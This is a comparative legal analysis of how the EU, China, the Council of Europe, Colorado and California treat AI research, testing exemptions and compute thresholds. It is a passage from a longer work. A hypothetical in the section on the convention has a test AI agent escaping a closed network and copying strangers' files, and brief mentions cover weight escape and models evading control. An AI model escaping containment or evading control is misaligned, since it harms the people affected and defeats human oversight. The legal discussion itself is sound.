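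Article 60 lets developers test high-risk systems without joining a sandbox. It keeps much of what Spain proposed in October 2023, including official approval of a testing plan, the limit of six months with one extension, and the right of participants who withdraw to have their data deleted. The authority's silence counts as approval after 30 days instead of 45, unless national law rules that out. The other main conditions are:

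- Participants give informed consent, with a limited exception for police tests.
- Qualified people oversee the test, and they must be able to reverse or disregard what the system decides.
- The developer registers the test, reports serious incidents and is liable for damage.

Article 60 covers only high-risk systems. The developer of an ordinary system can apply to a sandbox or accept that the test counts as first use. Accepting this usually adds little burden, because the Act imposes few requirements on ordinary systems. Both the definition and Article 60 refer to systems, not models, so they are hard to apply when a developer tests a general-purpose model that has no single intended purpose.

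### What the 2026 amendments changed

The "Digital Omnibus on AI", the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), amended the Act and came into force on 27 July 2026. It did not change Articles 2(6), 2(8) or 3(63), and it did not add a definition of scientific research. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy, shows both exemptions in Article 2 unchanged.

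They did change the rules on testing. Article 60 previously covered only the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring. Developers can now also use it for products covered by the EU safety laws in Section A of Annex I, such as medical devices. The hospital in Case B could therefore use Article 60 if its system counts as high-risk, but it must still follow the separate rules on testing medical devices.

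A new Article 60a covers products in Section B of the same annex, such as aircraft and, since the omnibus, machinery. Each member state decides whether to allow real-world tests of these products and, if so, writes its own framework and notifies the Commission before using it. The framework must include an agreed testing plan and most of Article 60's safeguards. The required safeguards do not include the condition that people can reverse the system's decisions, perhaps because nobody can undo a machine's physical actions.

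The omnibus also moved the deadline for each member state to open at least one sandbox to 2 August 2027. It lets the AI Office run its own, mainly for systems built on a general-purpose model from the same developer, and requires the office to give smaller companies priority. A single plan now covers both a sandbox project and any real-world tests it includes.

The omnibus postponed the main requirements for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for products under Annex I, but it did not postpone the testing rules. If a developer tests a recruitment system on real applicants without a plan, an authority might treat the test as first use, but the requirements this would normally trigger do not apply yet. The deterrent behind Article 60 is therefore probably weaker now than it will be in 2028, when the Act takes full effect according to European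 Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025).

### Is a project exempt?

The following questions should settle most cases if a reader takes them in order.

1. **Has anyone released the system or model in the EU, or started using it there?** If so, the pre-market exemption is over: go to question 3. A model also counts as released if its provider has built it into a system that is on the market or in service.
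2. **Will all the testing take place in a laboratory or simulation?** If so, the work is exempt under Article 2(8), whatever its purpose. If not, go on.
3. **Did someone build it specifically for scientific research?** If it is an ordinary product that scientists happen to use, it is not exempt: go to question 5.
4. **Is scientific research its only purpose, both in development and in use?** If so, it is exempt under Article 2(6), including any tests in the real world.
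5. **If it is not exempt, which duties apply?** An unreleased high-risk system can go through a sandbox or Article 60. Many other systems have few duties or none, and Article 2(12) separately exempts a good deal of open-source software.

Question 4 will cause the most argument. According to the notice *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*, developers and researchers have already asked the Commission to explain how Articles 2(6) and 2(8) work in practice, especially in pre-clinical research and product development. A drug company's laboratory does both kinds of work, often with the same system.

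## 2023–2024: where China, the Council of Europe and Colorado drew the line

While the EU was finishing the AI Act, China, the Council of Europe and Colorado were also deciding how to treat research. China exempted all work that did not reach the public. The Council of Europe exempted unreleased systems unless testing them might interfere with people's rights. Colorado exempted research that followed the federal ethics rules for studies on people, but repealed that exemption before it took effect.

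### China: no public service, no duties

China's internet regulator and six other government bodies issued the country's rules on generative AI (AI that produces text, images, sound or video), according to the Library of Congress' *China* (2023). A draft from April 2023 applied to anyone "researching, developing or using" generative AI products to serve the public in mainland China. Han Kun Law Offices' *《生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法》与征求意见稿对比* (2023) compares the draft with the final rules and shows that the final version dropped "researching and developing" from that sentence.

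The final interim measures, the Cyberspace Administration of China's *生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法* (2023), took effect on 15 August 2023. Article 2 applies them to services that generate content for the mainland public. A separate paragraph exempts companies, universities, research institutes and other bodies that develop or use the technology but "have not provided generative AI services to the (mainland) public" (translation from the Emerging Technology Observatory's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*).

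This exemption doesn't require the work to be scientific, to meet an ethical standard, or even to be research. In *平衡与发展*, Han Kun lawyers 段, 蔡 and 金 (2023) credit public comments for the change and see two benefits: developers have far less to comply with while building a model, and companies can use generative AI to make their own staff more efficient without worrying about these rules.

The company in Case C, which uses an unreleased model to build the next one, is clearly exempt in China. China's clause covers internal use of any kind, so it goes further than Portugal's 2021 request to the EU. The clause also seems to exempt a developer whose only customers are abroad.

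Article 2 leaves unclear whether a trial with a thousand invited users serves the "public". The university in Case A, which uploads its model's weights, is also hard to classify, because publishing a file is not obviously a "service". However, somebody who downloads the model and runs a public chatbot on it is providing one.

At least one later rule kept the same boundary. The Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于印发《人工智能生成合成内容标识办法》的通知* (2025) requires labels on AI-generated content. It takes its scope from earlier rules, applying to online service providers already covered by the 2023 measures, the rules on recommendation algorithms or the rules on "deep synthesis", the technology behind deepfakes. A laboratory that serves nobody online therefore has no labelling duty either.

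### The Council of Europe: what a test could do to people

The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation with 46 member states, separate from the EU. It adopted its Framework Convention on AI on 17 May 2024 and opened it for signature in Vilnius that September. The United States, Canada, Japan and eight other non-European states joined the negotiations as observers. The convention binds states, which must make sure that AI developers and users respect human rights, democracy and the rule of law.

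Article 3(3) of the Council of Europe's convention (2024) exempts research and development on systems "not yet made available for use", unless "testing or similar activities" could interfere with human rights, democracy and the rule of law.

The first half of this rule depends on the system's stage of development, much like the EU's pre-market exemption. The second half depends on the test's effect. The EU excludes real-world testing from its pre-market exemption even when the test is harmless, whereas the convention exempts a harmless field trial but not a dangerous laboratory test. The developer's motive doesn't matter under either text.

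An effect-based rule matches the law's purpose, and a company cannot escape it by calling a project science or postponing a release. But it is hard to apply in advance, because a researcher has to assess a test's risks to find out whether the duty to manage risks applies. The threshold is also low, because "potential" interference is enough. Almost any test that uses personal data could interfere with somebody's privacy, so under a strict regulator the exemption could cover little.

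The wording leaves other questions open:

- **One value or all three?** Article 3(3) joins human rights, democracy "and" the rule of law. Read literally, a test that threatened only privacy would stay exempt. The explanatory report by the Council of Europe (2024) uses "or" when it describes which systems the convention covers, which is surely what the drafters meant.
- **Does training count?** The exception covers testing and "similar activities". The explanatory report lists data collection, development and testing as separate stages in a system's life. A developer could argue that gathering millions of private photographs for training is not testing, whatever it does to people's privacy.
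- **Available to whom?** The convention does not define "made available for use". A company that gives an unreleased model to its own engineers may have made it available, and then the exemption would be over.

The explanatory report, which is not an authoritative interpretation of the convention, states that exempt research should still follow human rights law, domestic law and recognised ethical and professional standards. It also states that once research produces systems people can use, those systems should in principle comply with the convention, "including in regard to their design and development". The exemption is therefore partly provisional, because a team that ignored the convention during research may have to answer for its design choices later.

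Two articles of the Council of Europe's AI convention apply to research even when the exemption holds. Article 13 calls on states to enable controlled environments where developers can test systems under official supervision. Under Article 25(2), states exchange information about AI's effects on rights, including risks that "have arisen in research contexts". So a government may have to tell other governments about a danger it learned of from an exempt project.

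The convention may end up stricter on public researchers than on private ones. States must apply it directly to public authorities, which the explanatory report defines as public-law bodies "of any kind or any level". That probably includes many state universities. For private companies, including frontier AI companies, each state may choose between applying the convention's principles and taking "other appropriate measures", which need not involve new legislation.

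The Council of Europe's convention does not bind a state that has signed but not ratified it. The Council's treaty office lists the states that have ratified. The EU's equivalent of ratifying the convention is "concluding" it, and EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2025)265* (2025) reproduces a proposed decision to do so.

### Colorado: research under ethics rules

Colorado's governor signed the state's AI Act on 17 May 2024, the same day that the Council of Europe adopted its convention. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) would have required developers and deployers to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination by "high-risk" systems, which make or substantially influence important decisions about matters such as jobs, loans, housing and health care.

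The act had two main research clauses. One protected research, testing and development before a system or model was "placed on the market, deployed, or put into service", except for testing under real-world conditions. This clause resembles the EU's pre-market exemption too closely to be a coincidence, and the act used the EU phrases "placed on the market" and "put into service" without defining them. A draft amendment from the Colorado General Assembly also closely matched the EU's exception for general-purpose models still in research, but it is absent from the signed act.

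The other clause had no EU counterpart. It protected scientific or statistical research that met all of these conditions:

- It was "public or peer-reviewed".
- It was in the public interest.
- It obeyed other applicable ethics and privacy laws.
- It followed either 45 CFR 46 or the relevant requirements of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medicines and medical devices.

45 CFR 46 is the US federal regulation that protects people who take part in research. An ethics committee, called an institutional review board, generally has to approve a study before it begins, although some low-risk studies need no full review. The board checks that the risks to participants are reasonable relative to the expected benefits and that participants give informed consent. The rules mainly apply to research that the federal government conducts or funds. Colorado would have extended them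 to privately funded researchers who wanted the exemption.

Making these rules a condition solves a problem with the EU's scientific research exemption, which is that someone has to work out from first principles whether a project is responsible science. With the condition, a committee has already examined the plan, and the researcher has a document to show. That mattered in Colorado, where anyone who claimed an exemption had to prove that they qualified. The requirement for public or peer-reviewed work would have made the clause hard for a company that keeps its findings secret to use.

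However, review boards exist to protect the people in a study. Under the federal rules, the research risks they consider should not include the possible long-range effects of applying the knowledge gained. A board could therefore properly approve a study that is safe for its 50 volunteers but produces a dangerous model. A good deal of AI research also has no human subjects. A team that trains a model on published text and tests it on mathematics problems may have nothing to submit to a board, so the ethics condition would place few limits on its work.

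Colorado's act also did not apply to research supporting an application for federal approval, such as FDA approval of a medical device. It excluded much work under contracts with the Commerce Department, the Defense Department and NASA, unless the system helped to decide who got a job or a home. Using a system solely to test one's own product for bias did not count as discrimination under the act.

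### Colorado starts again

These clauses never took effect. Attempts to amend the act failed in the 2025 legislative session, according to *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026) by the privacy group EPIC. Legislators did postpone its start from February to 30 June 2026, according to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler. On 27 April 2026, a federal court temporarily blocked enforcement (Scace, 2026, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*). The governor signed a replacement on 14 May, and Morrison Foerster (2026) confirms that the 2024 act will not take effect.

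The replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. It mostly requires documentation, notices to the people affected, and a chance for them to correct data and ask for human review. In May 2026, Davis Wright Tremaine warned in *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026) that a lawsuit by Elon Musk's xAI could delay the act.

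Both main research clauses are gone, along with the reference to 45 CFR 46, the exclusion of real-world testing and the rule on who must prove an exemption. In their place, the definition of a developer excludes anyone who develops and uses a system "solely for research purposes", provided the system is not used in a consequential decision in the research. It also excludes anyone who develops and uses a system internally and does not supply it to others for such decisions.

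These exclusions apply only to developers. An employer that builds its own tool for ranking job applicants counts as a deployer, not a developer, under the new act, so it must still notify applicants. The research exclusion adds little, because the act already covers only systems that materially influence consequential decisions.

The 2026 act is stricter for some researchers. If a university tests a system for ranking applicants and lets the rankings influence whom it admits, it now has to notify the applicants, because the research affects real decisions about them. Under the 2024 act, approval from a review board and a plan to publish might have earned the university an exemption. Colorado's test now depends on what a system does to people rather than on whether researchers behaved properly. This is closer to the Council of Europe's approach, though it covers a much shorter list of effects.

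### The hospital and the escaped test

| Law | What a researcher must do to stay exempt | Who judges |
|---|---|---|
| China, 2023 | Not offer the service to the mainland public | The researcher at first, then regulators |
| Council of Europe, 2024 | Keep the system unavailable for use and avoid tests that could interfere with rights | Each state, which must have an independent oversight body |
| Colorado, 2024 (repealed) | Meet the public-interest and ethics conditions, or stop before release and before real-world testing | A review board for many studies on people, then the attorney general, with the burden of proof on the researcher |
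| Colorado, 2026 | Use the system only for research and keep it out of consequential decisions | The researcher at first, then the attorney general |

China's measures probably would not cover the university hospital in Case B, which is testing a diagnostic system on patients. Many diagnostic systems classify scans instead of generating content, and one that only doctors use is not obviously a service to the public. The measures might apply if patients could ask the system questions directly.

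The convention would probably apply to the hospital, because a wrong diagnosis could interfere with a patient's rights. Approval from an ethics committee would help show that the hospital had managed the risk, but would not restore the exemption. Colorado's 2024 act would have let the hospital test on patients if it met the ethics conditions or was preparing an application to the FDA. The 2026 act has a similar effect because it exempts most health-care providers that come under federal health privacy law, as well as medical devices under FDA oversight. The hospital is exempt as a health-care provider, and the research exclusion would not help it if the system influenced patients' access to care.

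Suppose a company tests an unreleased AI agent on what it believes is a closed network, but the agent gets out and copies strangers' private files. Test models broke into outside systems in a similar way in 2026. China's measures would not apply, because the company offered no service to the public. Neither Colorado act would help the strangers, because both concern decisions about matters such as people's jobs and loans. They would have to rely on other laws, such as those against hacking.

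The convention could apply to this test. Copying private files interferes with privacy, and the agent's escape is good evidence that the test had the potential to cause this. The company might reply that its network looked secure and that a test should be judged by what a careful person could have foreseen. The strangers would have a harder argument if the agent had only damaged a firm's servers, because the convention does not expressly regulate the economic side of AI. Even if they won, the convention would oblige a state that had ratified it to address the risk and, where the state's human rights obligations require it, to make a remedy available, but it would not fine the company.

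## 2024: California's SB 1047 and the dispute over academic research

California state senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024 to stop very large models from causing mass casualties or damage of at least $500 million. He started from how much computing went into a model, whereas Colorado's legislators and the Council of Europe's negotiators started from what a system might do to people. Most researchers' models were too small for the bill to cover, but developers of larger models would have had duties before they trained anything. Both houses passed the bill at the end of August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September.

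### Which models the bill covered

The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) applied to developers of "covered models". A new model was covered if its training took more than 10^26 operations and that computing cost more than $100 million. Anyone who fine-tuned a covered model (trained it further on new data) became the developer of a new one if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. From 2027, a state agency could have changed the operation thresholds but not the dollar amounts, which would only have risen with inflation.

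Earlier versions of the bill covered more models. In May, Wiener (2024) wrote in *An Open Letter to the AI Community* that the bill targeted models trained with 10^26 operations "or those with similar capabilities". As training methods improved, a university might have matched such a model with much less computing and come under the law. Wiener acknowledged that some people had good-faith concerns about academic researchers, and he promised to make clear that those researchers would face no new requirements. According to Transformer's *SB 1047 is 'not looking to cover startups'*, he then announced the $100 million test, which a model would have to meet in addition to the 10^26 test to be covered.

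Until June, the bill also let a developer avoid most duties by certifying that a model would have no hazardous capabilities, but the developer had to decide this before training the model. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) quotes the California Chamber of Commerce, which called this requirement a catch-22. The committee agreed and removed the exemption, adding that it made little sense to treat large models as inherently risky and then excuse some of them completely.

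No version of the bill seems to have exempted universities from the safety duties. In the final text, academics hold two of the nine seats on a new Board of Frontier Models, and the agency has to consider their views when it updates the thresholds. The June version required operators of large computing clusters to charge everyone on the same published terms, but let them give academic institutions a discount. The final bill omits both the rule and the discount.

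The bill might not have covered public universities, because of how it defined a "person". The definition includes individuals, companies and corporations, and ends with "any other nongovernmental organization", which suggests that everyone on the list is outside government. Stanford, a private university, plainly counts. The University of California could have argued that it doesn't, although it is legally a corporation and corporations are on the list. The question would rarely have come up because the threshold was so high.

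### What 10^26 operations cost

The $100 million test depends on the price of computing, so two identical models trained a few years apart could have had different legal positions. Suppose that a chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, about 40% of the H100's peak speed. The number of chip-hours is then:

10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^14) ÷ 3,600 ≈ 69 million

At $2 per chip-hour, training a model with just over 10^26 operations costs about $139 million, so the law covers it. The same model falls outside the law at $1 per chip-hour, because training it costs about $69 million. The compute and cost thresholds coincide at $1.44 per chip-hour.

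| Price per chip-hour | Cost of 10^26 operations | Training compute a model must exceed to count |
|---|---|---|
| $3 | $208 million | 10^26 |
| $2 | $139 million | 10^26 |
| $1 | $69 million | 1.44 × 10^26 |
| $0.50 | $35 million | 2.88 × 10^26 |

Faster chips have the same effect unless their rental price rises in proportion. The Assembly committee noted that if 10^26 operations came to cost less than $100 million, and models of that size turned out to be dangerous, the legislature would have to pass another law to cover them.

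The bill required developers to calculate training costs using the average market price of cloud computing at the start of training. A company with its own chips could not use its lower internal costs, and a university could not treat donated computing as free. But each developer made its own assessment, which only had to be reasonable, so a developer just above the threshold would have had some room to argue about prices. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, conceded that the cost test made the exact threshold slightly harder to know, but he rejected the idea that anyone who could spend $100 million on computing was too small to comply.

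The start-up in Case D, which has rich investors and hardly any revenue, would have received no special treatment under SB 1047, because the bill's coverage depended on the value of the computing used to train a model, not on the developer's revenue.

### Duties before training and the exception for testing

The first set of duties applied before training began. The developer had to secure the model, prepare to shut it down, publish a safety protocol with any necessary redactions, and put senior staff in charge of the protocol. The protocol had to explain how the developer would test for critical harm, the bill's term for the disasters it aimed to prevent. It also had to address the possibility of someone using the model to create another dangerous one.

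A second set of duties applied before the developer released the model or used it for a purpose "not exclusively related to the training or reasonable evaluation" of that model or to legal compliance. The developer had to assess whether the model could cause critical harm, keep test records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests, add safeguards, and try to make the model's actions traceable. If an unreasonable risk remained, the developer could not release the model or put it to such a use.

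The bill therefore both regulated research and partly exempted it. A company could train and thoroughly test a model that might prove too dangerous to release, provided it had the security and the protocol in place first. This order makes sense because nobody can find out exactly what a model can do without training it. It also avoids the flaw in the exemption that the committee removed.

The exception for testing was fairly narrow. Consider three teams inside a company that has trained a covered model but not yet done the second set of duties:

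- One team checks whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon. This is evaluation, so the exception applies.
- Another uses the model to search for new drugs. This may be excellent science, but it doesn't evaluate the model, so the company must complete the second set of duties first.
- A third studies how the model represents grammar. The bill doesn't define "reasonable evaluation", and the answer could go either way.

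The company in Case C, which uses an unreleased model to build the next one, would probably also have had to complete the second set. The exception applied only to training and evaluating "the covered model", not to building its successor. SB 1047 therefore treated much internal deployment like a release. China's measures exempt internal deployment, and the EU's position is disputed. This was probably the strongest part of the bill for anyone worried about frontier companies using research exemptions to avoid regulation.

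These duties would have applied only to developers. A university chemist who downloaded a covered model and used it to look for drugs would have had none of them. The chemist would have become a developer only by fine-tuning the model with 3 × 10^25 operations, which costs about $42 million at $2 per chip-hour.

The bill also required developers to report safety incidents to the attorney general within 72 hours, with no exception for testing. Reportable incidents included the escape of a model's weights and a model acting without a user's request, if they demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. A test model that broke out of a laboratory network might have counted as a reportable incident even if no one outside the company had used it.

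### Professors on both sides

Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, made the best-known academic case against the bill in a *Fortune* commentary on 6 August 2024, which predicted a "death knell" for academic AI (Li, 2024). Li conceded that academic models fell below the threshold, but argued that universities would cross it if the country rebalanced its investment towards public research. Li also expected the bill to make developers less willing to share and collaborate, leaving students and researchers with fewer open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download) to learn on.

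Researchers at seven University of California campuses, along with graduate students and postdoctoral researchers from Stanford and the University of Southern California, signed a joint statement raising the same fear about the supply of open-weight models. CalChamber (2024), the news service of a business lobby that opposed the bill, reported that they expected a chilling effect on open-weight releases. They also called forecasts of AI risk unscientific. Three Berkeley academics head the list of 228 signatories to a later *Open Letter* asking Newsom to veto the bill.

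Eminent academics supported the bill too. On 7 August, Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024), in *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell*, called it the "bare minimum" for effective regulation. Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton had both won the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, and Stuart Russell taught at Berkeley, like several of the bill's opponents. They pointed out that only the very largest start-ups could afford a $100 million model. That point applies even more strongly to universities, though the letter didn't discuss them.

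A week later, Bengio (2024) answered Li directly in *California's AI safety bill will protect consumers and innovation*, an article that Wiener's office helped to place. Bengio repeated the point about cost and added that openness is not always good. Once a developer releases a model's weights, it cannot take them back. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *Dear Fei-Fei*, also objected that Li had not made the $100 million limit clear, though her article does mention it.

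The cost argument refutes the claim that SB 1047 would have regulated ordinary academic work in 2024, but not the claim about the supply of open models, which depends on what large companies would have done with their next models. An academic who never trains a model with more than 10^23 operations may still rely on weights from a company that trains above 10^26. *Coalition letter on California bill SB 1047*, published by the think tank R Street, made this point about safety research itself, much of which requires access to a model's weights. Mozilla (2024), writing with the open-model groups EleutherAI and Hugging Face, also stressed that open models lower the barriers for academic institutions.

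It is hard to know how much the bill would have reduced the supply of open models to academics. It applied only to future models above the threshold, so every open model that academics were already using would have stayed available. But Bengio accepted that compliance would be more than a formality for much more advanced open models. If some of those models were too dangerous to release, the bill was meant to keep them from everyone, including academics. The two camps disagreed less about the threshold than about how likely that danger was.

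### Who answers for a changed model

Academics often modify models that other people have released, so it mattered who would be responsible for the results. SB 1047 mostly left responsibility with the original developer. Before release, that developer would have had to take reasonable care to prevent the model and its "derivatives", such as copies and versions combined with other software, from causing critical harm. A linguist who fine-tuned a released model on medieval letters, for example, would have had no duties under the bill.

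This protected the linguist but gave the company a reason not to release the weights. The Assembly committee doubted that a company could guarantee the safety of every modified version. OpenAI has reported that a model's behaviour starts to change after fine-tuning on 50 to 100 examples, which the committee put at roughly 200,000 tokens. According to leaked figures, OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 13 trillion tokens, 65 million times as many. Yet the original developer of a model trained with 10^26 operations would stay responsible for it until somebody had used 30% of that number of operations to modify it.

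An early June draft had set the cut-off at 25% of the original training compute, so the original developer of a larger model would have been responsible for larger modifications. Worse, the draft exempted derivatives from most duties even if the original developer owned them, so a developer could have copied its own model to other machines and claimed that the copy was exempt. The committee closed this loophole and replaced the percentage with 3 × 10^25 operations.

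In August the legislature added the $10 million test for fine-tuning, apparently with a drafting mistake. Read literally, the final text counts a copy fine-tuned with less than 3 × 10^25 operations as a derivative only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million. A copy fine-tuned for $50,000 would then not be a covered model, and its fine-tuning would not make it a derivative. The legislature is very unlikely to have intended this. In his *Guide to SB 1047*, Mowshowitz assumed, as most readers probably did, that fine-tuned models stayed derivatives until they reached the threshold. In any case, the original developer would have had to describe in its protocol how it tested for the risks of later modifications.

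### The "kill switch"

Li also objected to what critics called a kill switch. Researchers might hesitate to build on a model if its developer had to be able to shut it down at any time. The final text doesn't support this fear, because it defined a "full shutdown" as stopping the training of a covered model and stopping any models and derivatives that the developer controlled. Wiener told Zoe Lofgren, a member of Congress who had raised the same objection, that the duty ended once a model had left the developer's possession (Wiener's *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047* (2024)).

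Critics had better grounds for objecting to earlier drafts. One draft defined a shutdown as stopping every copy held by the developer or the operator of a computing cluster. It excluded some openly licensed copies, but the Chamber of Commerce found the sentence doing so needlessly hard to interpret. The June amendments were clearer, but their definition still listed "a covered model" without saying that the developer must control it. The final text added that condition.

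The only remaining power to shut down other people's work belonged to operators of very large clusters, who had to be able to cut off a customer who used enough computing to train a covered model. A university renting a few hundred chips for a month would have used far less than that. Mark Lemley, a law professor at Stanford, still thought compliance would be a significant burden for companies releasing open models, since they cannot track what others change or ensure that an off switch works (Stanford Law School's *Is a "Rogue AI" Catastrophe Coming?*).

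### The August amendments

Wiener made several other concessions in August. He replaced criminal penalties for perjury with civil ones, according to a press release quoted in the forum post *Californians tell your reps to vote yes on SB 1047*. He also dropped a planned state division for overseeing frontier models (Carnegie Endowment, 2024). The amended bill required developers to take "reasonable care" instead of providing "reasonable assurance" that a model would not pose an unreasonable risk. Reasonable care is a more familiar legal standard, based on a developer's conduct and not on a guarantee of the outcome.

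The changes won over some of the industry. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote on 21 August that the bill's benefits now "likely outweigh" its costs, though he wasn't certain, as Campus Technology's *Anthropic Announces Cautious Support for New California AI Regulation Legislation* (2024) reports. OpenAI remained opposed because it expected the bill to slow innovation, according to Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* (2024). The amendments did less for academics who worried that fewer companies would release their model weights. The $10 million test reassured people who modified models, but a company deciding whether to release its weights still had to consider what others might do with them.

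### CalCompute

Wiener's main offer to academics was CalCompute, a public computing cluster. The letter in May promised start-ups and academic researchers low-cost access to it. If universities fall behind because they can't afford chips, this access would help them far more than an exemption from a law that would hardly have affected them.

The final bill provided much less than this. It set up a consortium of 14 people, some of them from universities and national laboratories, to design the cluster and report to the legislature by January 2026. The consortium was to place CalCompute within the University of California if possible. This work could start only if the legislature funded it in a later budget.

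A well-funded CalCompute would also have tested Li's prediction that public investment would bring universities under the law. At the speed assumed above, 10^26 operations would occupy about 7,900 chips for a year. A state cluster could conceivably have that many, but it would have to give them all to one project. A university consortium that trained a model this way would have had the same duties as a company, though the bill's supporters could reasonably reply that its model would carry the same risks.

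### The veto

In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected to using a model's size as a measure of risk. He argued that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a "false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be equally or more dangerous. He also criticised the bill for ignoring whether a system worked in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or used sensitive data, and for applying strict standards to large models even when they performed the most basic functions.

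Newsom's veto message doesn't mention the harm to universities that Li and the Californian researchers had predicted. He praises the state's research institutions and expresses concern about innovation in general, but his argument against the threshold doesn't depend on academics' objections.

A law that followed Newsom's reasoning could have been worse for academics, because the size threshold was what kept them outside SB 1047. A small protein-design model might pose a real biological risk, and a university group could easily train one. A law that covered dangerous models of any size would apply to such groups unless it exempted them in some other way. A law based on high-risk settings would cover the hospital in Case B, which is testing a diagnostic system on patients, but it might not cover the company in Case C, which keeps its model in-house.

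The objection that small models can be dangerous is sound, but it doesn't show that large ones need no special rules. SB 1047 was never presented as covering every risk, and a legislature can regulate frontier developers in one law and dangerous biological tools in another. The complaint about basic functions is also weaker than it sounds, since a developer would have assessed a model as a whole and not each of its uses. Newsom's call for rules that keep pace with the technology was more persuasive. The state agency could have updated the compute thresholds every year, but the $100 million test would have exempted more and more large models as computing got cheaper.

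On the day of the veto, Newsom announced that a group of experts would help the state develop "workable guardrails". Li was one of them, according to TechRepublic's *California Governor Vetoes Proposed AI Safety Bill*.

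## 2025–2026: size thresholds in California, New York and Illinois

The experts whom Newsom asked for help when he vetoed SB 1047 published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) on 17 June 2025. Fei-Fei Li, who had opposed the bill, led the group with Jennifer Tour Chayes, a dean at Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who heads the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. The report does not argue for or against any particular bill. Its chapter on which developers a law should cover discusses thresholds but not an exemption for universities.

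### What the experts advised

The chapter compares four things a threshold could measure.

| What the threshold measures | Example from another field | The experts' view |
|---|---|---|
| The developer, such as its number of staff | Firms with 10 employees or fewer keep fewer injury records | Generally undesirable for AI |
| The cost of development, such as training compute | US clean-air permits for plants that emit 100 or 250 tons a year | Not on its own, and at most as a first filter |
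| The model, such as its score on a hacking test | A limit on lead in children's products | Promising, but it is unclear which tests to trust |
| The impact, such as the number of users | EU rules for platforms with 45 million monthly users | Promising, but developers of open models may not know who uses them |

The experts advised legislators to choose the measure that fits the law's aim. A law meant to spare start-ups could use the size of the business, while a law against misuse could use the model's capabilities. Their practical tests included how early a developer can know whether the law applies and whether outsiders can check. Developers can know training compute early, but nobody can measure impact until after release, so a law based only on impact would never apply to a model that stays in the laboratory.

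The experts warned that thresholds based on the developer could miss small organisations that build influential and risky models. The Chinese company DeepSeek had shown that a small organisation could do this, and even OpenAI and Anthropic were fairly small by headcount. A threshold based on company size could also cover huge firms in other industries that are only experimenting with AI. The experts wanted governments to be able to replace whichever measure they chose, as well as change the number.

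### Two tiers of developer in SB 53

Newsom signed the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) on 29 September 2025. It combines two of the measures the experts had criticised, training compute and company size, which removes some of the problems. A carmaker with high revenue has no duties unless it trains a model that passes the compute test. A developer that passes the compute test has only light duties unless it also has high revenue. The combination does not address the experts' other worry, a small company with a powerful model.

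The law covers only "foundation models", which learn from broad data, produce general output and can adapt to many different tasks. A model that only designs proteins is therefore outside the law, however much computing went into it. A foundation model becomes a "frontier model" when its training takes more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning and other material changes by the developer. If a company uses 8 × 10^25 operations for the first training run and 3 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning (training by reward), the total is 1.1 × 10^26 and the model is a frontier model.

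A "frontier developer" is someone who has trained a frontier model, or started to, and has used or intends to use more than 10^26 operations on it. This wording protects academics who modify other people's models. Suppose a university group downloads a frontier model and fine-tunes it with 10^21 operations. The resulting model took more than 10^26 operations to train in total, but the group used only a hundred-thousandth of the threshold, so it is not a frontier developer. SB 1047 achieved a similar result with a separate threshold for fine-tuning.

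A "large frontier developer" also had gross revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year, counting its affiliates. An affiliate is a company that controls the developer, is controlled by it, or has the same owner. A start-up owned by a technology giant is therefore large, but a minority stake without control does not make a start-up large.

| Duty | Who has it | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
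| Publish a basic transparency report | Every frontier developer | On deploying a new or substantially modified frontier model |
| Report critical safety incidents to the state | Every frontier developer | Within 15 days of discovery |
| Make no misleading statements about catastrophic risk | Every frontier developer | At all times |
| Let safety staff report serious dangers without retaliation | Every frontier developer | At all times |
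| Publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" for managing catastrophic risk | Large frontier developers | At all times, with a yearly review |
| Add summaries of risk assessments to the transparency report | Large frontier developers | On deployment |
| Send the state summaries of assessments of risk from internal use | Large frontier developers | Every three months by default |

The basic report is short. It gives the developer's website and contact details, and the model's release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and any restrictions. A developer can include all this in the technical document that companies usually publish with a new model.

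"Catastrophic risk" means a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or evading control.

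The law's penalty clause applies only to large frontier developers, which can be fined up to $1 million per violation. A smaller frontier developer that fails to report an incident breaks the law but faces no fine under that clause. Its safety staff can still sue if it retaliates against them.

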